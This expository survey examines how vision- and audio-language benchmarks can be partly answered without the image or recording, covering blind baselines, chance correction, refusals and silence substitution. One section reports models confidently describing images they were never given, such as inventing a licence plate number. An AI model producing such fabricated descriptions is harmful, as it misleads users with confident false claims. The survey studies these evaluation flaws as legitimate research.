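MMAU's small test split is divided almost evenly among speech, sound and music. MMAR sorts its items by seven combinations of the three, so its other 706 items include mixtures. The last column for MMAU-Pro includes 625 open-ended questions and the 87 instruction-following items mentioned earlier. Speech makes up 33% of the MMAU split, 29% of MMAR and 17% of MMAU-Pro. A model that improved by ten points on speech alone would gain 3.3 points overall on the MMAU split and 1.7 on MMAU-Pro.

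A benchmark can include many languages but cover some of them thinly. *MAEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that turn recordings into numerical vectors, covers more than 100 languages in 30 tasks. Some languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can compare a model's performance in them across tasks. The paper also describes a skew towards Western music and "standard speech patterns", and notes that many tasks use clean studio recordings. A model could score well on the benchmark and still have trouble with a regional accent on a noisy phone line.

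*MuLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long recordings, fixes its question counts in advance. It covers 16 languages and eight domains, such as news and storytelling, with 30 questions on meaning for each pairing of language and domain, or 3,840 in total. Each group of 30 has eight factual questions, eight on reasoning, seven on timing and seven that draw on distant parts of the recording.

This makes the languages comparable overall, with 240 questions each, but the groups are small. For a model that scores about 50%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 6 points for a language and 18 points for one language in one domain. The benchmark also has 1,198 questions about sounds, with no equal quota because some sounds are rarer in the available recordings. If they were spread evenly, there would be about nine per group.

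### Repeated questions

A benchmark can have thousands of items and still ask much the same thing over and over. Song and colleagues estimated the variety in their video benchmarks with the Vendi score. They turned each item's frames and question into numerical vectors, v and t, scaled to length one. The similarity of items i and j is then

Kᵢⱼ = (vᵢ · vⱼ)(tᵢ · tⱼ)

so two items count as alike only if both their videos and their questions are alike. From the table K of all these similarities for n items, they compute

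VS = exp(−Σ λₖ log λₖ)

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are non-negative numbers that add up to one and describe how the set divides into groups of similar items. If 200 items have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 1/200 and the score is 200. If all 200 are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. Twenty unrelated groups of ten identical items give a score of 20. Song and colleagues call the score for a draw of 200 items the effective size.

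Among 114 of the 115 benchmarks in the audit, the median effective size was 32, and 39 benchmarks scored 20 or less. The score falls quickly even when there are no copies. If every pair among 200 items had a similarity of 0.5, the effective size would be about 28. The median therefore doesn't mean that a typical benchmark could drop 168 of every 200 items without loss. Some similarity is unavoidable when all the items are English questions about everyday videos. The highest value for any benchmark in the audit was 70, for MME-VideoOCR, so it is more realistic to compare the median with 70 than with 200. The ranking of benchmarks was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.90 between the original ranking and the one Song and colleagues obtained when they used other models to produce the vectors.

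They also directly counted near-duplicate questions, which make up at least half the items in 63 benchmarks. This count compares only the wording of the questions. A stricter check, for items that also share the video, the options and the answer, removed 368 of 34,274 sampled items (1.1%). So most of the repetition comes from asking the same question about many different videos.

Repeated questions are not necessarily a flaw. All of the questions in IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics, are near-duplicates, and its effective size is only 5. But its correct answers are evenly divided between the two options, so the repeated question doesn't reveal the answer. The balanced set of open and closed doors in the previous section would be just as repetitive, and no text-only model could beat chance on it. Repetition becomes a problem when the answers repeat too, or when a builder presents a test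 of one narrow skill as a test of a broad one.

Repetition can also change the score. Song and colleagues weighted each item by one divided by the size of its group of duplicates, so that ten versions of a question counted as one. Accuracy changed by more than 1% on 93 benchmarks. This alone doesn't show whether any two models would swap ranks.

A tenth of the items use a video that also appears in another benchmark. PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI share 191 of the roughly 300 questions sampled from each, so a model's scores on the two largely reflect the same questions.

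### Whether a model uses the skew

Counting finds only the patterns that someone thought to tally, whereas training a text-only model on the questions can find ones that nobody suspected.

A count also does not show that a model relies on a skew. A model with no exposure to VSI-Bench or similar data cannot have learned that "2" is the answer to more than half of the benchmark's counting questions, although it may still answer "2" because small numbers are common. Testing whether a model relies on the skew requires running it on items where the most common answer is wrong.

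Kafle and Kanan tested the MCB-A system on TDIUC's questions about whether an object is present. After training on earlier datasets, including one in which 79% of "Is there a" questions have the answer "yes", it got 86.3% of the "yes" questions right but only 11.2% of the "no" questions. With those accuracies, it would score about 71% on a test with 79% "yes" answers and 49% on an evenly balanced one. After training on TDIUC's balanced questions, the same system got 95.02% of the "yes" questions and 92.26% of the "no" questions right, so it was capable of learning the task.

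## Image benchmarks tested without the images

A model given only the text can use all the patterns in it at once, including patterns nobody thought to count. Testers usually remove the image from each prompt and leave the question, options and instructions unchanged. They then rerun the model on the whole benchmark, score the answers by the same rules, and compare them item by item with those from the original run.

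The image can help on some items and hurt on others, and the input gain shows only the net effect. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova et al., 2026) tested three models on the 1,500 items of MMStar with and without images. On 5.0% of the items, the models did better on average without the image.

### The first runs, in 2024

Most vision-language models are built by attaching a vision component to a text-only language model, called the backbone. A tester can therefore get a blind score from the backbone alone or from the complete model with the images removed. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns against comparing a text-only model with a multimodal one, because the multimodal model has more trainable parameters, which can raise its score even if the visual information is irrelevant.

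*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* tried both methods on six benchmarks. On MMMU, where chance was 22.1%, some of the results were:

| Model (backbone) | Backbone alone | Complete model, no images | Complete model, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey-Chat (Qwen-7B) | 19.8 | 32.4 | 37.1 |
| TinyLLaVA (Phi2-2.7B) | 20.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna-7B) | 29.9 | 29.9 | 34.4 |
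| GPT-4V (GPT-4 Turbo) | 41.2 | 45.1 | 53.6 |

Measured against its backbone, Monkey-Chat seems to gain 17.3 points from the images. Measured against itself without images, it gains 4.7.

The paper attributes the difference between the first two columns to benchmark questions leaking into the models' multimodal training. Its most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, which scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points above its backbone, Mixtral-8x7B. But some backbones also refused to answer or replied in the wrong format. With two worked examples in the prompt to prevent this, Mixtral rose from 25.7% to 35.1%, cutting the gap to 8.5 points. Qwen-7B rose to 30.6%, less than two points below Monkey-Chat. The comparison is a little uneven because only the backbones received the examples, but it suggests that much of the apparent leakage was due to answering style.

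Refusals can push a score far below chance. Qwen1.5-72B scored 8.8% on the SEED benchmark, where random guessing gives 24.3%. With two examples, it scored 40.7%, and its average over the six benchmarks rose from 26.9% to 43.6%.

The same study produced a stronger result by counting how many of eight text-only models answered each item correctly. At least six did so on 57.2% of the items in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. If all eight models guessed independently among four options, at least six would be right on about 0.4% of items.

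Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, trained 23 models with different vision components and compared their scores with images, their scores without images, and the scores expected from random guessing. On the image questions of ScienceQA and on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, images added less than 5 points on average. They concluded that these benchmarks may not depend much on vision. But a small gain can also mean that the models interpret images poorly. In the 2024 study that tested the backbones, images added 3.3 points for LLaVA-1.5, 19.3 for GPT-4V and 28.0 for InternLM2-XC2 on the same MathVista questions.

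The models without images scored clearly below random guessing on two other benchmarks, MMVP and the perception part of MME. Tong and colleagues take these scores as a sign that vision is especially important there, but a lack of information can only bring a model down to chance. A lower score must have another cause, such as refusals or a consistent preference for wrong answers.

### One success among 27 models

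*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (January 2026) reports that models can answer over 70% of VQA v2 without the images. The DatologyAI team ran 27 models, each with 1 to 10 billion parameters, on only the text of 33 datasets. The team flagged an item as "blind-solvable" if enough of the models answered it correctly.

The exact count is for three datasets combined, in which the team flagged 158,841 of 220,413 items, or 72.07%. VQA v2 supplies 214,354 of the 220,413 items, and MMBench and MMMU-Pro supply the other 6,059. The flagged share of VQA v2 alone is between 71% and 74%, depending on how many of the other 6,059 items the team flagged.

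For VQA v2, "enough" meant one model out of 27, according to the paper's main text, though one figure's caption implies two. The team chose this strict threshold for open-ended answers because a model is unlikely to guess an exact answer by luck. But if each of the 27 models had a 5% chance of guessing an answer, and the guesses were independent, at least one model would be right on 75% of the items. VQA v2 also contains many yes/no questions, which the test flags as soon as two models disagree. Real models often make the same guesses, so chance alone would flag fewer items than it would if the guesses were independent. Still, the 70% is the combined result of 27 models, and a single model's score without the images could be much lower.

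Multiple-choice sets had a higher limit. For questions with four options, the team's rule was to flag any item that more than six models answered correctly. But 27 models guessing at random would average 6.75 correct answers per item, so the rule would flag about 53% of the items in a test even if the text contained no clues to the answers.

The paper also reports the average input gain for some skills. In the table, "grounding" means locating an object that the text describes.

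| Skill | Items flagged | Average input gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 41.6% | 60.2 |
| Grounding | 27.7% | 42.3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 19.0% | 14.9 |
| Mathematics | 47.8% | 13.0 |

The DatologyAI team interprets the small gains in mathematics and spatial reasoning as evidence that models answer these questions from the text. The high share of flagged items in mathematics supports this interpretation for that category. For example, one question is how often Mary writes the digit 2 when she writes the numbers from 1 to 30, which can be answered without a picture.

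The explanation is doubtful for spatial reasoning, because the team flagged fewer items there than for any other skill in the table. The models did badly on these questions even with the images. The best scored 36.8% on the cleaned-up spatial set and most scored below 25%, which left little room for a gain. By contrast, the team flagged many counting items, because small numbers are easy to guess in 27 attempts, but the images still raised the average counting score by 60 points.

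### How much accuracy leading models keep

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. Three of their six benchmarks were medical or biological, and two of the others consisted of videos. They removed the images and changed nothing else, so a prompt could still tell the model to rely on "the visual evidence in the image". On average, the models' accuracy without the images was 70 to 80% of their accuracy with them. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

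These ratios are not corrected for chance, which matters most for VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks. Its 430 questions about radiology images are all yes/no, so a model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 67% of its accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues give the number of correct blind answers for three of the benchmarks, so these results can be corrected for chance. The full scores below are theirs. The other figures are not in their paper and were calculated from their counts using the formula for the chance-corrected share. Chance is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

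| Benchmark | Model | Full score | Blind score | Blind ÷ full | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
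| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro keep about half of their above-chance accuracy without the images, and Gemini-3-Pro keeps between a quarter and a third. These shares are well below 70 to 80% but still large, especially on MMMU-Pro, whose builders had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

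The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that every model's accuracy without the images was larger than its gain from adding them on every benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without the images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. Perhaps the counts and the claim come from different runs.

Gemini-3-Pro scores higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro on all three benchmarks with the images and lower on all three without them. It may be worse at answering from the text alone, or it may decline to answer more often when the image is missing; the count of correct answers does not show which. Because newer models do not necessarily score higher without images, these ratios are a poor guide to models released since mid-2026.

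### Telling the model that the image is missing

Vision-language models often describe images they were not given. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", which Gemini-3-Pro answered with a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Every model they tested gave confident visual descriptions in reply to more than 60% of the questions on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

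To find guessable questions, benchmark builders often tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions of MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro twice without images. In one run, they added that the image had been removed and that the model should take its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower with this added instruction on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

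The cause is uncertain. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model treats its answer as a guess, it answers more cautiously and relies on obvious clues in the question. When it answers as if an image were present, it may also use patterns in the benchmark that it could not describe. In support, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which could happen if the model had learned which answers are typical of a particular benchmark.

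Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that blind answers come from two different processes. In one, the model answers from the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability a model gives to the correct answer a* after reading the question with the probability it gives after a prompt that contains no question content:

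PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | empty prompt)

For Ovis2.5-2B, a small vision-language model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, this means the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable on MMMU-Pro and about a third less probable on VQA-RAD. Yet on VQA-RAD, too, models often answered as if they had seen a scan, which Ben-Levi and colleagues attribute to the second process. If they are right, telling a model that there is no image could stop that process and so remove any correct answers it produced. They call the idea a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational.

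The drop in accuracy may have a simpler explanation. The added instruction revealed that the image was missing, asked for a guess, and asked for a written reason. Any of these could have lowered accuracy, and testing them separately would show which did.

A benchmark builder who only tells models to guess will probably overlook some questions that they can answer from the text. If the image is removed without telling the models, some refuse to answer. It is safer to run both versions and treat the higher score as a minimum estimate of how much can be answered from the text. However, the second run also gives a model another chance to guess any single question correctly.

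### Separating a missing gain from coincidence

MMStar's builders chose its items so that models would need the image. Degtiarev and colleagues tested it with two small open models, InternVL3-8B and Ristretto-3B, and with OpenAI's gpt-5-nano. On 303 of the 1,500 items (20.2%), the three models' average accuracy was the same with the image as without it.

Some of these ties are coincidences. Suppose a single model gets 60% of items right with the images and 25% right without them, and the two results are independent. It will be right both times on 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% of the items and wrong both times on 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%, so the image will seem not to help on 45% of the items. A tie is less likely with three models, because their average score on an item with the image has to match their average without it.

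Degtiarev and colleagues used a permutation test to estimate how many ties to expect by coincidence. They shuffled the blind results among the items, keeping the three models' results for each item together, and counted the ties again. The shuffle breaks only the link between an item's blind result and its result with the image, so it preserves each model's blind score and the models' tendency to succeed on the same items.

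In the 999 shuffles, the average share of ties was 17.0%, and no shuffle reached the observed 20.2%. The p-value, which estimates how often coincidence alone would produce a share this high, is (0 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.001. The observed share exceeds the shuffled average by 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 items.

On 164 of the 303 tied items, every model was wrong both with and without the image. On 26, or 1.7% of the benchmark, all three models were right both times. On the remaining 113, the same number of models were right in each run, though not necessarily the same models. Items that are too hard for all three models or have a wrong recorded answer also produce ties, and they can add to the excess because the shuffle separates failures on the same item. The excess of 48 items therefore does not establish that models can answer those items from the text.

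There were 7.5 points more ties than expected in science and technology and 6.6 more in mathematics, but 1.7 fewer in coarse perception, which covers the general content of a picture. Degtiarev and colleagues note that this fits with models using knowledge in place of the image, but that only a review of the items could confirm it. Mathematics questions that are too hard for small models would produce a similar pattern.

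Wrong answer keys seem a less likely explanation. The researchers flagged 134 items on which every readable answer was the same option but differed from the key. These items were most common in the two perception categories (11.6% and 14.4% of items) and less common in mathematics.

The method worked poorly on yes/no questions. HallusionBench has 951 of them, which its builders had already labelled according to whether they depend on the image. If the item-by-item gain measured this dependence, it should be larger for the image-dependent questions. But in pairs with one question of each kind, Degtiarev and colleagues found that the image-dependent question had the larger gain 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance.

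### When a model declines to answer

In the blind run on MMStar, 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's replies contained no answer option that the scoring program could read. If the program counts all of those as wrong, the model cannot score above 32.5%, even if the text alone is enough to answer more of the questions. Replacing the unreadable replies with random guesses would have added, on average, the unreadable share times the 25% chance level, which is shown in the last column of the table.

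| Model | Unreadable, with images | Unreadable, without images | Points that blind guessing would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ristretto-3B | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-nano | 10.3% | 67.5% | 16.9 |

A model that declines to answer therefore gets a lower blind score than one that guesses, and its input gain looks larger. This difference does not measure how well either model interprets images. Scoring only the readable replies does not fix this, because a model may answer mainly when its confidence is fairly high. Not every unreadable reply is a refusal. GPT-5-nano sometimes answered in ordinary prose, which a second language model could interpret but the simple program could not.

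Refusals probably affected the permutation test too. Because gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to two-thirds of the blind questions, its results are little help in identifying which ones can be answered from the text alone. Without gpt-5-nano, the excess of ties rises from 3.2 points to 7.7. Leaving out either of the other models instead gives 3.6 or 3.7, so the smaller number of models does not explain the jump.

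Testers therefore need to report how often each model failed to answer, and they should count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones. Filling in missing answers can distort the results more. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' software replaced some model answers with answers from the answer key, and it found only 12 of the 134 items on which the models agreed with each other but disagreed with the key.

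Very low blind scores need the same check. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, using the original questions and new, harder ones. On the original questions, the models scored 40 to 69% with the images and 5 to 9% without them. On the new questions, they scored 1 to 10% without the images. Singla and colleagues conclude that models cannot answer these questions from the text.

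However, their sources include ScienceQA and AI2D, where most of the eight text-only models in the 2024 study could answer about half the items. The scoring method may explain part of the contrast. Singla and colleagues had a language model compare each reply with the recorded answer, so "I cannot see an image" counted as wrong. Each model's refusal rate would show how much of the drop came from questions that need the image.

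## Audio benchmarks tested without the sound

Audio-language models also keep much of their accuracy when testers withhold the input they are meant to judge. The eight that Foo and colleagues tested have 3 to 30 billion parameters. They answered questions from MMAU's 1,000-item test split, MMAR and the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro under three conditions: the text-only backbone by itself, the complete model without audio, and the complete model with the recording. Foo and colleagues call the raw ratio of blind to full score the text-prior rate. The averages over the eight models, in per cent, were:

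| Benchmark | Chance | Backbone | No audio | Full audio | No audio ÷ full | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 65 | 45 |
| MMAR | 25.0 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 56.5 | 61 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 72 | 42 |

The last column is not in their paper. It comes from putting their averages into the formula for the chance-corrected share.

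The paper's headline figure is that models retain 60 to 72% of their scores without audio. After the correction for chance, they retain 29 to 45%. The correction also changes which benchmark looks worst, from MMAU-Pro to MMAU, although MMAU is only slightly worse on the corrected measure. MMAU-Pro looks worst on the raw ratio mostly because the models do poorly there even with the sound.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. On MMAU, DeSTA-2.5 scored 28.1% without audio and 65.2% with it, a corrected share of 8%. Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 60.9% and 75.0%, a corrected share of 72%. Testing only DeSTA-2.5 would suggest that MMAU is nearly impossible without audio.

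### What audio training adds to the blind score

Without audio, the complete models beat their backbones by 7.2 points on MMAU, 3.8 on MMAR and 6.5 on MMAU-Pro. Foo and colleagues conclude that training on audio strengthens the text prior. Some of the difference may only reflect answering style, as it did for image models, because a backbone that refuses or replies in the wrong format would also score lower. The backbone of Voxtral-Mini-3B, for example, scored 23.0% on MMAU, slightly below chance, while the complete model scored 39.6% without audio.

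Style is a less likely explanation for Audio-Flamingo-3. Its backbone scored 45.5% on MMAU, so the backbone could evidently answer in the right format. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has the same backbone, scored 48.7%, while Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 60.9%. On MMAR, Audio-Flamingo-3 did slightly worse than its backbone. Its audio training seems to have helped with the kind of question MMAU contains.

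In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two audio-language models on 10,446 multiple-choice questions about recordings. They then measured the improvement on MMAU and MMAR with the real audio and again with silence of the same length. The largest gain came from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers. It raised Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct's score on MMAU by 14.8 points with real audio and 11.2 with silence. On MMAR, the gains were 7.2 and 4.9. When they replaced every training recording with silence and tested the model with real audio, it still improved by 7.6 points on MMAU, but by only 2.1 on MMAR.

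Part of this improvement probably comes from better formatting. Before training, 17.2% of the model's replies on MMAU matched none of the options, and afterwards 7.6% did. Foo and colleagues got 63.9% from Qwen2-Audio-7B on the same 1,000 questions, far above the 45.2% that Chen and colleagues got before training. The two groups scored replies differently and may also have used different prompts. Foo and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which agreed with human markers on 97.2% of 185 awkwardly formatted replies, while string matching agreed on 26.0%. Still, a model's MMAU score can rise by almost 15 points while its input gain grows by less than four, so a higher score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of better listening.

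### Silence in place of the recording

Many researchers play silence or noise to the model instead of leaving the audio out. Li, Lin and Lee (2025) found in *When Silence Matters* that silence changes models' answers. They gave models written problems that need no sound and added five seconds of silence. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.2% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K with or without the silence, but 10.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong. On science questions, silence switched 15.7% of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers and lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points. Both models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling does not explain the switches. Longer silences had a larger effect.

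A tester who wants only an average score can therefore probably use silence. Silence is less suitable for deciding which items a model can answer without listening, because it may change the answers to a tenth of them. Foo and colleagues left the audio out for this reason.

The average blind score can also depend on how the audio is removed. In *HumMusQA*, Weck, Puentes and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash 320 four-option questions about music. It scored 55.9% with the real recordings, 42.7% with no audio, 39.8% with silence and 37.8% with noise. After correcting for chance, the share of the score that remains without the recordings is 57% when the audio is left out and 41% when it is replaced with noise. However, the prompt in the run without audio also told the model to answer from theoretical knowledge, so the audio was not the only difference between the runs.

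Noise can mislead a model, not just deprive it of information. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason about sound scored lower with noise than with no audio, and interprets this as a sign that the model bases its reasoning on the audio. If so, the model's score with noise underestimates how well it can do from the text alone.

### How much of a recording an item needs

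The second measure that Foo and colleagues propose is audio reliance. They cut each recording into N equal pieces, with N from two to five, and asked the question again with each piece alone. The retention rate is the average accuracy over the pieces divided by accuracy with the whole recording:

Rₙ = average accuracy with 1/N of the recording / accuracy with the full recording

Foo and colleagues call an item "audio-needed" for a model if the model gets it right with the full recording and wrong without it. On average, 29.1% of items on MMAU, 30.4% on MMAR and 22.2% on MMAU-Pro were audio-needed. An audio-needed item is "fragment-sufficient" if the model gets it right with at least one piece of the recording, and "cross-segment" if the model gets it wrong with every piece. Only 3.0 to 4.2% of the audio-needed items were cross-segment, which is about 1% of each benchmark. Foo and colleagues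 conclude that the benchmarks rarely require a model to combine information from across a recording.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks from the percentages, because each piece gives the model another chance to guess. With four options and five pieces, a model that guessed at random each time would be right at least once on 76% of items. The definition does not fix the number of pieces. If an item counts as fragment-sufficient when the model answers correctly from any of the 14 pieces produced by all four ways of cutting, random guessing would make 98% of the items fragment-sufficient, slightly more than the 96 to 97% observed.

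Real guesses are not independent, so lucky hits should be rarer here than these calculations imply. The model got every audio-needed item wrong from the text alone, and if a piece contains nothing useful, the model will often repeat the same wrong answer. Testers could measure the difference with a control, giving the model the same number of pieces from an unrelated recording and counting how many audio-needed items it solves at least once. Without that control, the 3.0 to 4.2% is best read as a lower bound on the share of items that need the whole recording.

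Averaging over the pieces avoids the problem of repeated guesses. The table shows the eight models' average accuracy with the full recording, with half of it, and with none. The final column, again calculated from the published figures, shows how much of the input gain remains when the model is given one half.

| Category | Items | Full | Half | None | Input gain | Gain kept with half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
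| Speech, MMAU | 333 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 65% |
| Speech, MMAR | 294 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 34.9 | 27.0 | 66% |
| Sound, MMAU | 333 | 72.8 | 68.3 | 47.2 | 25.6 | 82% |
| Speech, MMAU-Pro | 891 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 67% |
| Music, MMAU | 334 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 47.1 | 18.8 | 93% |
| Sound, MMAU-Pro | 1,047 | 44.5 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 2.9 | 72% |
| Open questions, MMAU-Pro | 625 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 67.9 | −1.9 | – |

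Half a music clip is nearly as useful as the whole, probably because an instrument or genre is audible throughout. Half a speech clip loses about a third of the gain from audio. This is consistent with a mixture of questions that either half can answer and questions whose answer lies in a single sentence, found in only one half. If all the questions were of the second kind, the average half would keep 50% of the gain. The loss therefore doesn't show that a third of the speech questions require the whole recording.

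The paper's retention rate is higher than these shares because it includes questions the models can answer from the text alone. On the sound portion of MMAU, models keep 94% of their full accuracy when given half the recording, but they still keep 65% when given none of it.

Some items can be answered from a written description of the recording. *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) describes a test by the team behind STAR-Bench, a benchmark of reasoning about time and space in sound. Replacing the audio with a machine-written caption lowered scores by 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR, compared with 31.5% and 35.2% on STAR-Bench's own two groups of items. A model could therefore do well on MMAU even if it got no more from the audio than a good captioning system does.

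### The mix of categories sets the apparent need for listening

The input gains in the table range from 27.7 points for MMAU's speech questions to −1.9 for MMAU-Pro's open questions, so a benchmark's overall gain depends heavily on its mix of question types. On a test made only of MMAU-Pro's speech and sound questions, the same eight models would gain about 20 points from the audio if 80% of the questions were speech, and about 7 if 20% were.

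A category's name is a poor guide to how much its questions gain from the audio. Audio raises the score on sound questions by 25.6 points on MMAU but by 2.9 on MMAU-Pro. The scores without audio are fairly close (47.2% and 41.6%), so most of the difference comes from the scores with it. The answers to the MMAU-Pro questions may be harder to hear, or the models may be missing something that a better listener would use.

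The negative gain on the open questions is also odd because free answers are rarely right by luck, yet these models score 67.9% without the recording. Foo and colleagues suggest that audio can distract a model when the text prior is strong. Alternatively, the judge, a language model with 7 billion parameters, may accept plausible answers too readily. Giving it plausible but wrong answers would show how often it does.

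As with images, models also get some items wrong with the recording that they got right without it. On MMAR, the audio-needed items make up 30.4% of the test, but the average gain is only 22.3 points because the models lost about 8% of items this way. Some of these losses are luck, since a model that guesses in both runs would get 19% of four-option items right without the audio and wrong with it.

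### Music questions and text-only models

On MuChoMusic, a set of four-option questions about pieces of music, text-only language models did about as well as models given the audio. *Are You Really Listening?* (Zang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 text-only models. The best scored 56.4%, and eight scored above 50%. Llama 3 8B did better than OpenMU, an audio-language model built from it. When Zang and colleagues replaced the music with noise, the audio-language models lost little accuracy, and one improved.

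The comparison between text-only and audio-language models is somewhat uneven. The text-only models often declined to answer the benchmark's standard prompt because they had no audio, so Zang and colleagues told them that they must guess and should think step by step. For the audio-language models, they used published scores because their own runs gave lower ones. Even without this comparison, the text-only scores are about twice the chance level.

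Text-only models can beat chance on these questions for two reasons. First, they can use general knowledge about music, such as that pop songs from the 1980s tend to have synthesizers. Second, one wrong option for each question is true of the recording but does not answer the question. The builders included it to help researchers diagnose errors, but it also gives a text-only model a hint about the music. In one item, the question is which instrument starts the piece, and the options are a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the tune because it is not an instrument and correctly chose the guitar because guitars often open folk and rock songs. Zang and colleagues later replaced the wrong options with ones that brought text-only models close to chance.

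Having experts write the questions does not remove the problem. Three music theorists with an average of 15 years' experience wrote the questions for HumMusQA. They answered each other's questions blind and flagged options that were too easy to eliminate. Gemini-2.5-Flash still scored 42.7% without audio. In one question, the phrase "very popular type of synthesizer sound" points to "supersaw", since the other options are basic waveforms. On the roughly 55 questions that Weck and colleagues classed as the hardest, the model scored 50.0% without the music and 50.5% with it. The exact figures are uncertain because there are so few questions, but making questions hard for human listeners evidently did little to prevent guessing.

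### Medical recordings

MedMosaic contains 46,701 questions about consultations, coughs, and heart and lung sounds. Its multiple-choice items have ten options, so chance on them is 10%. Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *MedMosaic*, ran three models without audio. Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 60.5% to 38.1%, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 42.8% to 30.8%, and Audio-Flamingo-3 from 24.1% to 21.0%. They take the drops as confirmation that the benchmark is not trivially solvable from text. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the largest categories and two smaller ones look like this:

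| Category | Items | With audio | Without audio | Input gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 11,754 | 66.6 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Speech with other sounds | 10,884 | 60.2 | 28.9 | 31.3 |
| Heart sounds | 9,729 | 47.2 | 51.2 | −4.0 |
| Open questions on speech | 5,706 | 74.8 | 55.7 | 19.1 |
| Coughs | 3,882 | 52.8 | 32.3 | 20.5 |
| Spoken questions | 1,812 | 52.7 | 9.9 | 42.8 |
| Lung sounds | 585 | 51.6 | 43.9 | 7.7 |

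The model answers heart-sound questions, which make up 21% of the benchmark, better without the recordings. Leaving these questions out would raise the overall gain from audio from about 22 points to about 30. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B shows the same effect more strongly. Without the recordings, its score rose from 33.8% to 42.5% on heart sounds and from 36.6% to 63.3% on lung sounds.

A blind score of 63.3% with ten options is hard to explain unless the right answers follow a pattern. One likely source of the pattern is Gemini-3-Flash, the language model that wrote the questions and answers. It may have worded the correct option differently from the rest, or made one finding the correct answer unusually often. Another model with similar tendencies could then predict its answers. Counting the recorded answers would test the second possibility. Human review was limited for a benchmark of this size.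 Two health professionals reviewed 145 questions, accepting 72.4% unchanged and rejecting 4.8%.

In the spoken-question category, the question is part of the recording. Withholding the audio presumably removes the question too, so a score at chance doesn't show whether a model uses shortcuts. The open questions have no simple chance level, because a language model marks each answer for correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity, and averages the four marks. A clear and relevant answer that is entirely wrong could therefore earn up to half marks, so the 55.7% scored without audio is less impressive than it looks.

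### When a benchmark passes

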